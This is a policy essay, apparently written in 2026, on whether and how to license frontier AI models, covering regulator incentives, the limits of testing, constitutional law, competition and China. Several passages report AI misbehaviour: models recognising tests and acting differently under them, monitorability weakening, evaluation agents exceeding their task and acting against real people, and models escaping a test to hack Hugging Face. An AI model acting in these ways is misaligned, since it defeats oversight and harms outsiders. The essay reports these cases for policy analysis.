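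The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses. With Tarn's 0.1 percent chance of disaster, skipping precautions would be the better choice in the model even if it made development only 1 percent faster, because the model leaves out the $1 trillion loss to everyone else. The warning about excessive punishment is therefore weak for technologies that mainly endanger outsiders. The results also depend on the race being short and the prize being much larger than the income developers earn along the way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, still lists the question of which institutions best align companies' goals with public safety as open.

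### How to pay a private regulator

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extended the race model to regulatory markets. Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see its decision before choosing how to behave. Regulators with good tests catch 60 percent of reckless companies, and those without them catch none. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

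Good tests cost the regulator one unit of profit, so the government pays 1.2 units to encourage them. The table shows what the regulator earns under three kinds of payment, assuming companies behave safely only when the tests are good.

| Government's payment | Regulator invests in good tests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching a reckless company | −1 | 0 |
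| Payment that government takes back if the regulator misses a reckless company | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good tests lead companies to behave safely, so the regulator has no one to catch and earns no bounty. The regulator then stops investing in tests, and the companies become reckless again. Only the refundable payment, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive," makes investment the better choice. In their simulations of 50 regulators and 50 companies, bounties had almost no effect. Refundable payments led many regulators to invest and made companies safer, though some regulators grew complacent once companies were safe.

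The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains a similar incentive, because a verification organization can lose its license for approving poorly protected models. But the developer pays the organization, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that treat them favorably. In the example above, the regulator gains only 0.2 units by investing, so the incentive would stop working if companies paid lenient regulators 0.3 units more than strict ones.

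Bova and colleagues also compared private regulators with a government agency that was equally good at catching reckless companies. The agency eliminated recklessness where safety was better for everyone, but it also punished useful risk-taking elsewhere. The private regulators did better overall because they stopped investing where their tests could not change companies' behavior. But excessive regulation mattered much less when Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, equal to, for example, 20 percent of the benefit of getting the technology early. That weakens the case for preferring private regulators in frontier AI, where the most serious dangers are to the public.

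The model leaves out collusion between companies and regulators and assumes that good regulators will want to take part. The refundable payment depends on government finding out what a private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that government would need to understand the newest AI systems and monitor companies independently. An agency with too few experts to license developers itself may also have too few to tell a good private regulator from a lenient one.

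## Could a regulator run the system, and would it survive in court?

A licensing agency has to distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and a developer it refuses to license may sue. The court will then ask what evidence the agency had, and weak tests would make the refusal harder to defend.

### How much a test can prove

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior during a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

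Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails a difficult hacking task might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts. In June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of past trends and some information from Anthropic. If a license required proof that a model lacked an ability, these tests could not provide it.

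When models become too capable for the tests to measure, developers may have to rely on opinion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work by February, so Anthropic based its assessment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the models well, but under a licensing law, a regulator using such a survey would be relying on the judgment of the applicant's employees.

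A fixed limit can also make a decision depend on a tiny difference. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a license depended on staying below 2, an error of less than 2 percent could change the outcome.

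Testing whether a model would misuse its abilities is harder still. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from models pursuing unintended aims was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

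A regulator might accept weaker tests if it could watch models closely after release, but monitoring is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

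Even a fairly accurate test would cause many wrong refusals if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the acceptable ones. The regulator would then refuse about 28 models, 19 of them acceptable.

| | Test finds the model dangerous | Test finds the model acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 9 | 1 |
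| 190 acceptable models | 19 | 171 |

The agency would refuse 28 models, 19 of them acceptable, and still approve a dangerous one. Retesting the 28 would correct most of the wrong refusals, but only if the second test did not tend to make the same errors as the first. Nobody knows the error rates of real tests for catastrophic risks.

Current tests give an agency good grounds to refuse a model that has shown a dangerous ability and lacks reliable safeguards, but an approval based on them does not prove that a model is safe.

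### Staff, money and time

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site. A regulator that placed six people at each of the five to ten American frontier developers would need 30 to 60 reviewers, plus lawyers, security staff and people to build new tests.

For 2024, Congress allotted at most $10 million to CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft would have been ten times as much, but only about 2 percent of the FDA's 2024 budget for medical product safety. The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that its own institute had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world, so CAISI's team was presumably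 smaller.

Higher pay alone would not solve the hiring problem. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies can pay several times that. Congress could exempt the agency from the pay scale, as it has exempted bank regulators, and charge applicants fees to cover the cost. But reviewers might still hope to work for the companies they review.

An agency would also need better access than outside evaluators usually get. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A statute could give officials full access and require them to protect trade secrets. But much of the redacted evidence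 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Reviews also have to keep up with releases. METR published its summaries of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 12 weeks apart. An agency that took 11 months, the FDA's median review time, would still have been reviewing the first model when the second was ready.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most testing only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a licensing agency had to stop testing for that long, developers would have to wait or release models without a full review.

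Regular reviews of the whole company could relieve some of this pressure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes them as more promising than judging a single model at release. They would fit a company-based license, though the agency would still need a quick check for models that improved sharply between reviews.

### When approval regulation works

Rules lighter than licensing face some of the same difficulties. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all have technical and institutional limits. Officials may be unable to verify what a company discloses. A registry needs a workable definition of what counts as a separate model, and auditors need agreed standards and independence from the companies they inspect.

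Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may not address the harm that prompted it, or may serve one public value while undermining another. For example, publishing details of a model could help outside researchers find its faults but also help attackers exploit them. These risks are good reasons not to treat a registry or an audit as an easy substitute for a license. But mistakes in licensing usually do more harm, because wrongly refusing a license keeps a useful product off the market, whereas an inaccurate registry entry leaves officials misinformed.

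Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation directly in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). In their account, it combines minimum requirements for experiments with a license that depends on the results. This works best when the regulator can define the product and experiments can reveal its main dangers. Frontier AI fits poorly in four ways:

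- The product is hard to define, partly because developers keep changing it.
- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms.
- Harm can spread to people who never used the product.
- Developers, cloud companies and businesses that build on a model share responsibility for what it does.

The third point can also support approval. A trial on consenting patients would not measure harm that spreads to outsiders, but such harm makes it dangerous to wait for evidence from the market. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. They expect that better tests and experience with other rules could overcome some of the problems.

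### Is an AI model speech?

A developer refused a license could argue that the government had violated its First Amendment right to free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are official acts that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterward. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified study of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. The standard associated with that case is whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

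The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect different answers for different parts:

- **Training algorithms** are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export an encryption program. The courts treated its source code as speech, although the ruling does not bind other courts.
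- **Parameters** are probably not protected, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks.
- **Text made with a model** is probably protected as the user's speech. The model itself has no speech rights.

A developer could challenge the view on parameters by arguing that a language model exists to produce language, so restricting its parameters restricts the speech people would make with them. It could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because of its effect on newspapers. Compared with selling access to a model, publishing its parameters also seems more like publishing a document. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have a stronger free-speech claim than one that sells access, even though a model can't be recalled once its parameters are published.

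Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will protect models and to write the law accordingly. They classify licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept with four safeguards:

1. clear standards for approval and refusal
2. a prompt decision
3. review by a court
4. a duty on the government to justify a refusal

Courts do not demand all of these from a content-neutral law, one that applies regardless of what the speech is about. The law must still give officials adequate standards to follow, and it must be substantially related to an important public interest. A rule that protected parameters from theft would probably qualify.

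A test of whether a model explains how to make a virus is harder to defend in court because it examines the content of the answers. A court might require the law to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a licensing law could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that the groups were about to attack. That reasoning fits biological weapons fairly well. It fits loss of control over AI less well, because judges may find that risk speculative, and it would give little support to a test of a model's political opinions.

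#### Who has to prove what

Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation can survive in court if legislators draft it carefully. Their conclusion is convincing for a law that lets the regulator refuse models with demonstrated dangers, but less so for the drug-style approval in *Certified Safe*, where the developer must prove that its model is safe. The fourth safeguard would require the government to justify each refusal.

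When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose an agency's tests of Tarn's new model, like METR's tests of Mythos 5, fail to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Tarn would get no license if it had to prove the model safe, but it could launch if the agency had to prove the model dangerous. A compromise would make Tarn supply the tests and security evidence, then require the agency to show why they were inadequate. This would be easier to defend in court, but the agency would sometimes have to approve models it had serious doubts about.

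The dispute has also reached draft legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the objections of Nathan Calvin, who complained that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic set an enormously high bar for officials to block a model. Better tests would make a high bar less dangerous, because the government could meet it more often when a model was unsafe.

### Authority from Congress

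An agency needs authority from a statute, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has become stricter about what that statute must say. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to shift electricity generation away from coal. The court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to settle a question of such economic and political importance. This rule, known as the major questions doctrine, would almost certainly apply to AI licensing.

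In 2024, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the courts' practice, followed since 1984, of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, so an agency that tried to build a licensing system out of an old law would be in a weak position. The export restriction on Anthropic in June relied on an older law. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act a risky basis for licensing because its purpose is to secure supplies, not to restrict products. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is not a regulator.

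Neither ruling stops Congress from creating a license. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can give an agency discretion, so Congress could tell the agency to set and update the limits on dangerous abilities. Congress would have to provide a principle to guide those choices, such as preventing mass casualties, because it can't hand over its basic power to make law.

#### Rules that take longer than models

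Under ordinary procedure, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days.

That is almost three times the 12 weeks between METR's two Mythos summaries, and it doesn't include the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. Complex rules may need a 180-day comment period. Mark and Scher say that separate approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

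Congress could waive much of this. Agencies can already skip public comment for good cause, and a 2012 survey by the Government Accountability Office found that they issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But courts read the exception narrowly. One court blocked the federal COVID-19 mask mandate for transport partly because the health agency had misused the exception.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from White House review and public comment. That would save months but make mistakes more likely, since comments let small developers and outside scientists point out problems before a rule takes effect. A less drastic solution would be to keep the general rules stable and put technical details in each license, as aviation regulators do for unusual aircraft. The agency would have to publish those decisions so that the next applicant knew what to expect.

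### A hearing for the developer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. This protects a company only if it has a legitimate claim to what it is losing. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when a public university did not renew it. A first-time applicant for an AI license could also have no right to a hearing, unless the statute entitled everyone who met the conditions to a license.

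A developer that already has a license would have a stronger claim to a hearing than an applicant would. Georgia used to suspend the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident without first considering whether they were likely at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension. Courts make exceptions for emergencies, and a 1908 decision let officials seize spoiled food before hearing from its owner. An AI agency could probably suspend a model that posed an immediate danger and hold the hearing soon afterward.

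To decide how much procedure is enough, courts weigh the company's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake. Unreliable tests increase that risk and so strengthen a developer's demand for a fuller hearing. Unlike the approvals in *Certified Safe*, the licenses Mark and Scher suggest would expire unless renewed, which would keep a developer from claiming an indefinite right to operate.

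A developer that was refused a license might also complain that officials had treated a competitor better. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court let the owner's claim proceed because the Constitution forbids such differences in treatment without a rational basis. An AI developer would rarely win on this ground if the agency had recorded its reasons.

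### What a statute could cure

| Problem | What Congress could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No agency has clear authority | Create the license in express terms | Disputes over how far those terms reach |
| Rules take too long | Set deadlines and waive some steps | The agency must still justify its rules with evidence |
| Too few experts | Provide money and higher pay | A small pool of people, many with ties to developers |
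| Companies withhold evidence | Require access and protect trade secrets | Evidence with several plausible interpretations |
| Unfair refusals | Require published criteria, a hearing and court review | Mistakes caused by unreliable tests |
| Free-speech challenges | Include the four safeguards and limit tests to severe dangers | The Supreme Court's eventual decision on whether models are speech |
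| Tests cannot rule out danger | Pay for research | No reliable test until researchers develop one |

Congress also could not remove a developer's constitutional right to seek compensation if refusing it a license amounted to taking its property. Mark and Scher leave open whether a company that had spent heavily on a model could win such a claim. The regulator would reduce the risk by deciding before the company spent most of the money.

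Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses a deadline. Letting the developer go ahead, as OpenAI's blueprint would, is risky if the agency is understaffed. Automatic refusal would be safer for the public but harder to defend under the First Amendment, because a prompt decision is one of the safeguards. Congress could instead let the agency ask a judge for a short extension if it had specific evidence of danger.

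## Would licensing protect the leading companies from competitors?

Critics have made the same objection to licensing since Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate in 2023, which is that it would shelter OpenAI and its largest rivals from new competitors. The argument has four steps:

1. Much of the cost of getting a license is the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. A large company can pay that cost more easily.
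3. Large companies employ most of the experts, so they help to write the standards and favor ones they already meet.
4. Licensing therefore raises barriers to entry, the obstacles that keep new companies out of a market.

The third step describes regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it.

### The critics' evidence

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, objected in the week of Altman's testimony. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, it warned that compliance costs would discourage entrepreneurs and that start-ups might stay small to avoid them. It cited Europe, which has few of the largest technology companies and where a privacy law, the GDPR, has had "mixed results". This is weak support because the GDPR is not a licensing law and Europe had few such companies before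 it took effect.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues mainly from economic theory. Lyons quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition", and adds that companies meeting the same requirements make more similar products, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. Lyons would rather let companies regulate themselves, with lawsuits to punish failures, and points out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model without any government order. But Lyons was writing in May, two months before OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

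Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, opposes licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The commission oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse and fair programming in return for their licenses. Over time the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect their holders' business.

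Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so licensing one means refusing another, but an AI agency could license every developer that met its standard. Wheeler's history is more useful as a warning that companies can keep the privileges of a license after its duties have ended. Wheeler instead proposes a new agency to enforce standards of behavior on all AI providers, which could burden many more small companies than a license for frontier models would.

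Airlines are a more extreme example. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers, or major airlines, in 40 years. The board could turn an airline away because it thought a route already had enough service. Many new airlines started after Congress began to remove the board's control of routes in 1978, even though they still needed separate safety certificates. An AI licensing law could avoid the board's mistake by forbidding the licensing agency to consider whether the market needs another developer.

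Drug approval is a closer comparison because it concerns safety. The Civitas Institute argues that clinical trials and long reviews have protected established drug companies from competition. Small biotechnology companies discover many new drugs, but they often sell them to larger companies before the expensive final trials. Under AI licensing, start-ups could similarly keep inventing things but sell to larger companies before they became serious competitors.

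### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a license costs every developer $50 million a year in tests, security and staff, the same compliance cost as in the earlier example of Tarn. For companies with $100 million and $20 billion in revenue, the shares are

$50 million ÷ $100 million = 50%

$50 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.25%.

The smaller company pays 200 times as large a share of its revenue. A delay would also hurt it more, because the larger company can keep selling its previous model during the review. If the smaller company has only one product and must wait 30 days to launch it, it loses about $8 million, or 8 percent of a year's revenue.

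The first two steps of the argument are therefore correct, but comparing a license's cost with revenue is misleading for a company trying to reach the frontier. Such a company may already spend $1 billion a year of its investors' money, and a license would add 5 percent to that. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* describes advantages that large companies have without any license, including control of computing infrastructure, training data and distribution channels. A license would be another barrier, but not the largest. It would matter most to a company that found a much cheaper way to build a capable model, which is also the competitor the leading companies have most reason to fear.

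### How far exemptions help

The proposals of 2026 exempt most small developers from their most expensive duties. If the $100 million company spent $300 million a year on AI, it would be exempt from both the audits in the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the testing duties in Anthropic's framework. That would remove its 50 percent burden and most of the critics' case about ordinary start-ups.

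The difficulty then moves to the threshold. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the frontier, and notes that the blueprint specifies neither where the threshold sits nor who pays. Suppose the $50 million cost begins at $500 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit. It would need another $250 million in revenue to recover the cost:

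$50 million ÷ 0.20 = $250 million.

A company that expected to grow only to $600 million would do better to stay below the threshold, as Americans for Prosperity predicted, but one that expected to reach several billion would not.

A spending threshold can apply to a challenger before it has any revenue. A start-up with no revenue that spent $1 billion a year on research would fall under Anthropic's framework if it trained a large enough model. It would not face the FRONTIER Act's audits, which apply only to developers that also have a minimum revenue. The FRONTIER Act puts less burden on new competitors, but a developer's lack of customers doesn't make its model safer, so a law that covers every dangerous model will have to put some burden on challengers.

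### Which companies asked for licensing?

If licensing mainly protected the leading companies, they would probably support it consistently, but OpenAI has not. Altman asked for licenses in 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. OpenAI later opposed California's SB 53, which requires no license. Its June 2026 blueprint would give nobody the power to block a model. In July it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that left out the independent tests every six months that Anthropic had supported in another version, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

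The Hugging Face hack seems to have changed OpenAI's position. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The September request goes further than the June blueprint if a failed evaluation could stop a release.

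Some executives had a simpler reason to want rules than excluding competitors, which was that rules would give them a predictable procedure. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, people who had backed President Trump's deregulation were complaining that the administration's improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

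Anthropic has moved more steadily toward stronger rules. It doubted binding regulation in 2023 but supported a power to block models in 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). Parts of the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June fit that accusation poorly. The framework would hold all models of equal capability to the same standard, let developers challenge decisions in court, and give compliant developers no immunity from lawsuits. But Karpf points out that government would be requiring tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so most of the new cost would fall on its competitors.

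#### Motive and effect

Economists use the story of Baptists and bootleggers to describe rules that serve both principle and profit. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Reason, a libertarian magazine, writes that in AI the two groups "now sit together in the open". Lyons accepts that Altman's safety concerns are genuine, and Karpf accepts that Amodei's are, but both expect the resulting rules to favor large companies. By the same reasoning, a rule can be worth having even if its supporters profit from it. The important questions are whether a qualified newcomer can get a license, at what price, and who decides what "qualified" means.

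The critics have a strong case about who decides the rules. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated the rules. If so, an independent regulator would not be enough, since it would enforce a statute that the leading companies had shaped. Khan wants policymakers to develop their own expertise instead of ratifying companies' proposals. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements together with the companies it measures. Khan warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. Public comment on new rules is one protection against that influence, which is a reason against Mark and Scher's proposal to exempt AI licensing from it.

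### Open-weight models

Licensing and competition conflict most sharply over open-weight models, which let a company build on an advanced model without training one or paying a frontier developer for access. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are published, so a license that required developers to monitor users or withdraw a model on request would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold.

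In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the leading American models, and officials reportedly considered stopping American companies from using such models. Twenty-five companies and organizations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, create competition among developers and cloud companies, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and repair faults in a model they can inspect.

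The signers had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and none of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google joined only after their absence had become news, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. The letter had 235 signers by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of its views on licensing, because Axios had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models.

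#### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On July 27 Anthropic published Amodei's reasons. He denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments.

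Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He did not agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and an exemption for weaker ones.

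Critics were unconvinced. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of a Chinese open-model start-up, said that who had not signed was "far more interesting than who did", The Next Web reported. Masnick objects to restrictions on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He regards distillation as a form of learning, not theft, while Anthropic wants to stop others from doing it on an industrial scale.

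The same tests would also affect open and closed models differently. Suppose Tarn's model can explain how to make a virus, but a separate filter blocks such requests. Tarn could pass the test if it kept the model on its own computers, but would fail if it published the parameters, because users could run the model without the filter. Open release would be more dangerous in this case, but restricting it would still leave closed models with less competition at the frontier. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, which may make open releases safer. Until such methods work, a law can limit the damage to competition by restricting open release only for models that have shown a severe danger in tests.

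### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbor

In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, proposed a trade that would increase the supply of open models. Under its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, leading developers would get a safe harbor from antitrust law, though not from lawsuits over harm, so they could cooperate on safety and on preventing theft of their models. In return, they would release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

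The schedule matters because American open releases have been voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them. Once the weights are public, many cloud companies can offer the same model, and competition among them pushes its price toward the cost of running it.

The proposal would give large companies a benefit in exchange for something their smaller competitors need. It might attract few developers, though, because each would be giving away a version of what it sells, and Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for an antitrust waiver. It would also leave the leading companies to decide which models everyone else builds on. Because the evaluation has to be right the first time, it would be wiser to release older models, whose developers would already know how people had misused them.

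### Benefits for license holders only

Adding benefits to a license can widen the gap between large and small companies. In the earlier example, a liability shield was worth $80 million a year to Tarn but only $16 million to a start-up with $1 billion in assets. If each pays $50 million for its license, the results are:

| Company | Cost of license | Value of shield | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
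| Tarn | $50 million | $80 million | Gain of $30 million |
| Start-up | $50 million | $16 million | Loss of $34 million |

The shield makes the license a net subsidy for Tarn but still a loss for the start-up. Exempting the start-up from licensing would remove that loss but also deny it the shield. If agencies bought AI only from license holders, the start-up would also lose federal customers. Small developers would need a cheap way to qualify voluntarily for the benefits. Without one, the law should not attach benefits that affect competition to the license, an approach closer to Anthropic's framework.

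### Ways to keep the market open

Dividing duties into tiers, such as the FRONTIER Act's three levels, makes the threshold less abrupt. A grace period of a year or two after a company moves up a tier would help further, but it would weaken oversight while a new developer was growing fastest.

Fee waivers have a precedent in drug regulation, where the FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. But fees are only part of the cost. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund could pay evaluators. If each developer contributed 0.25 percent of its revenue, the company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $50 million and the one with $100 million would pay $250,000. The largest developers would probably resist, because they would be paying for most of their competitors' tests.

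Having several certifiers would let a start-up go elsewhere if one treated it unfairly, and might lower prices. It would also let a careless developer look for a lenient certifier, unless government assigned the evaluators, as Anthropic's framework suggests. Khan notes that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

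Congress could also require antitrust officials to conduct a **competition review** of the licensing standards before they take effect and every year afterward. The officials could compare how long newcomers and established companies wait for licenses, what they pay, and how often they are refused. Any antitrust safe harbor would need similar supervision, because cooperation on safety can raise concerns about companies limiting output or dividing up markets (Felstead, 2025). If the review found that a requirement kept out qualified newcomers without reducing danger, the licensing agency should have to change it.

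## Does competition with China count for or against licensing?

Some critics would oppose licensing even if Congress made licenses cheap and open to newcomers, because Chinese developers would not need them. In May 2023 Americans for Prosperity warned that licensing would let China "further close the gap on U.S. leadership in AI". The full argument is that the United States leads narrowly, licensing would delay American developers, the country would lose its lead as a result, and that loss would be worse than the dangers licensing prevents. There is good evidence that the lead is narrow, mixed evidence on delay, and poor evidence about what losing the lead would mean.

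### How far behind are Chinese models?

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, American developers made every model at the frontier, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the Chinese model was about eight months behind when tested in April 2026. Epoch AI also finds that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind closed models on average.

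The gap in hacking ability is similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 was a June model from Anthropic, though not its most capable.

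Estimates in percentages make the two countries look closer. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between their top models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3 percent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

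These percentages depend heavily on the test. Two models that answer nearly every question correctly may score within 3 percent of each other but differ widely on harder work. In a joint American and British assessment in July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The assessment included building a working attack from a known software flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

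Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag American ones depend on the method, because developers release models at intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 154 in May, and a Chinese model scores 150 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the American model that scored just below it and four months behind the one that scored just above. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 in mid-February, which gives a gap of almost seven months.

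The gap may also have stopped shrinking. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A lead of four to nine months fits most of the 2026 estimates, so the critics are right that it is narrow.

### What a review holds up

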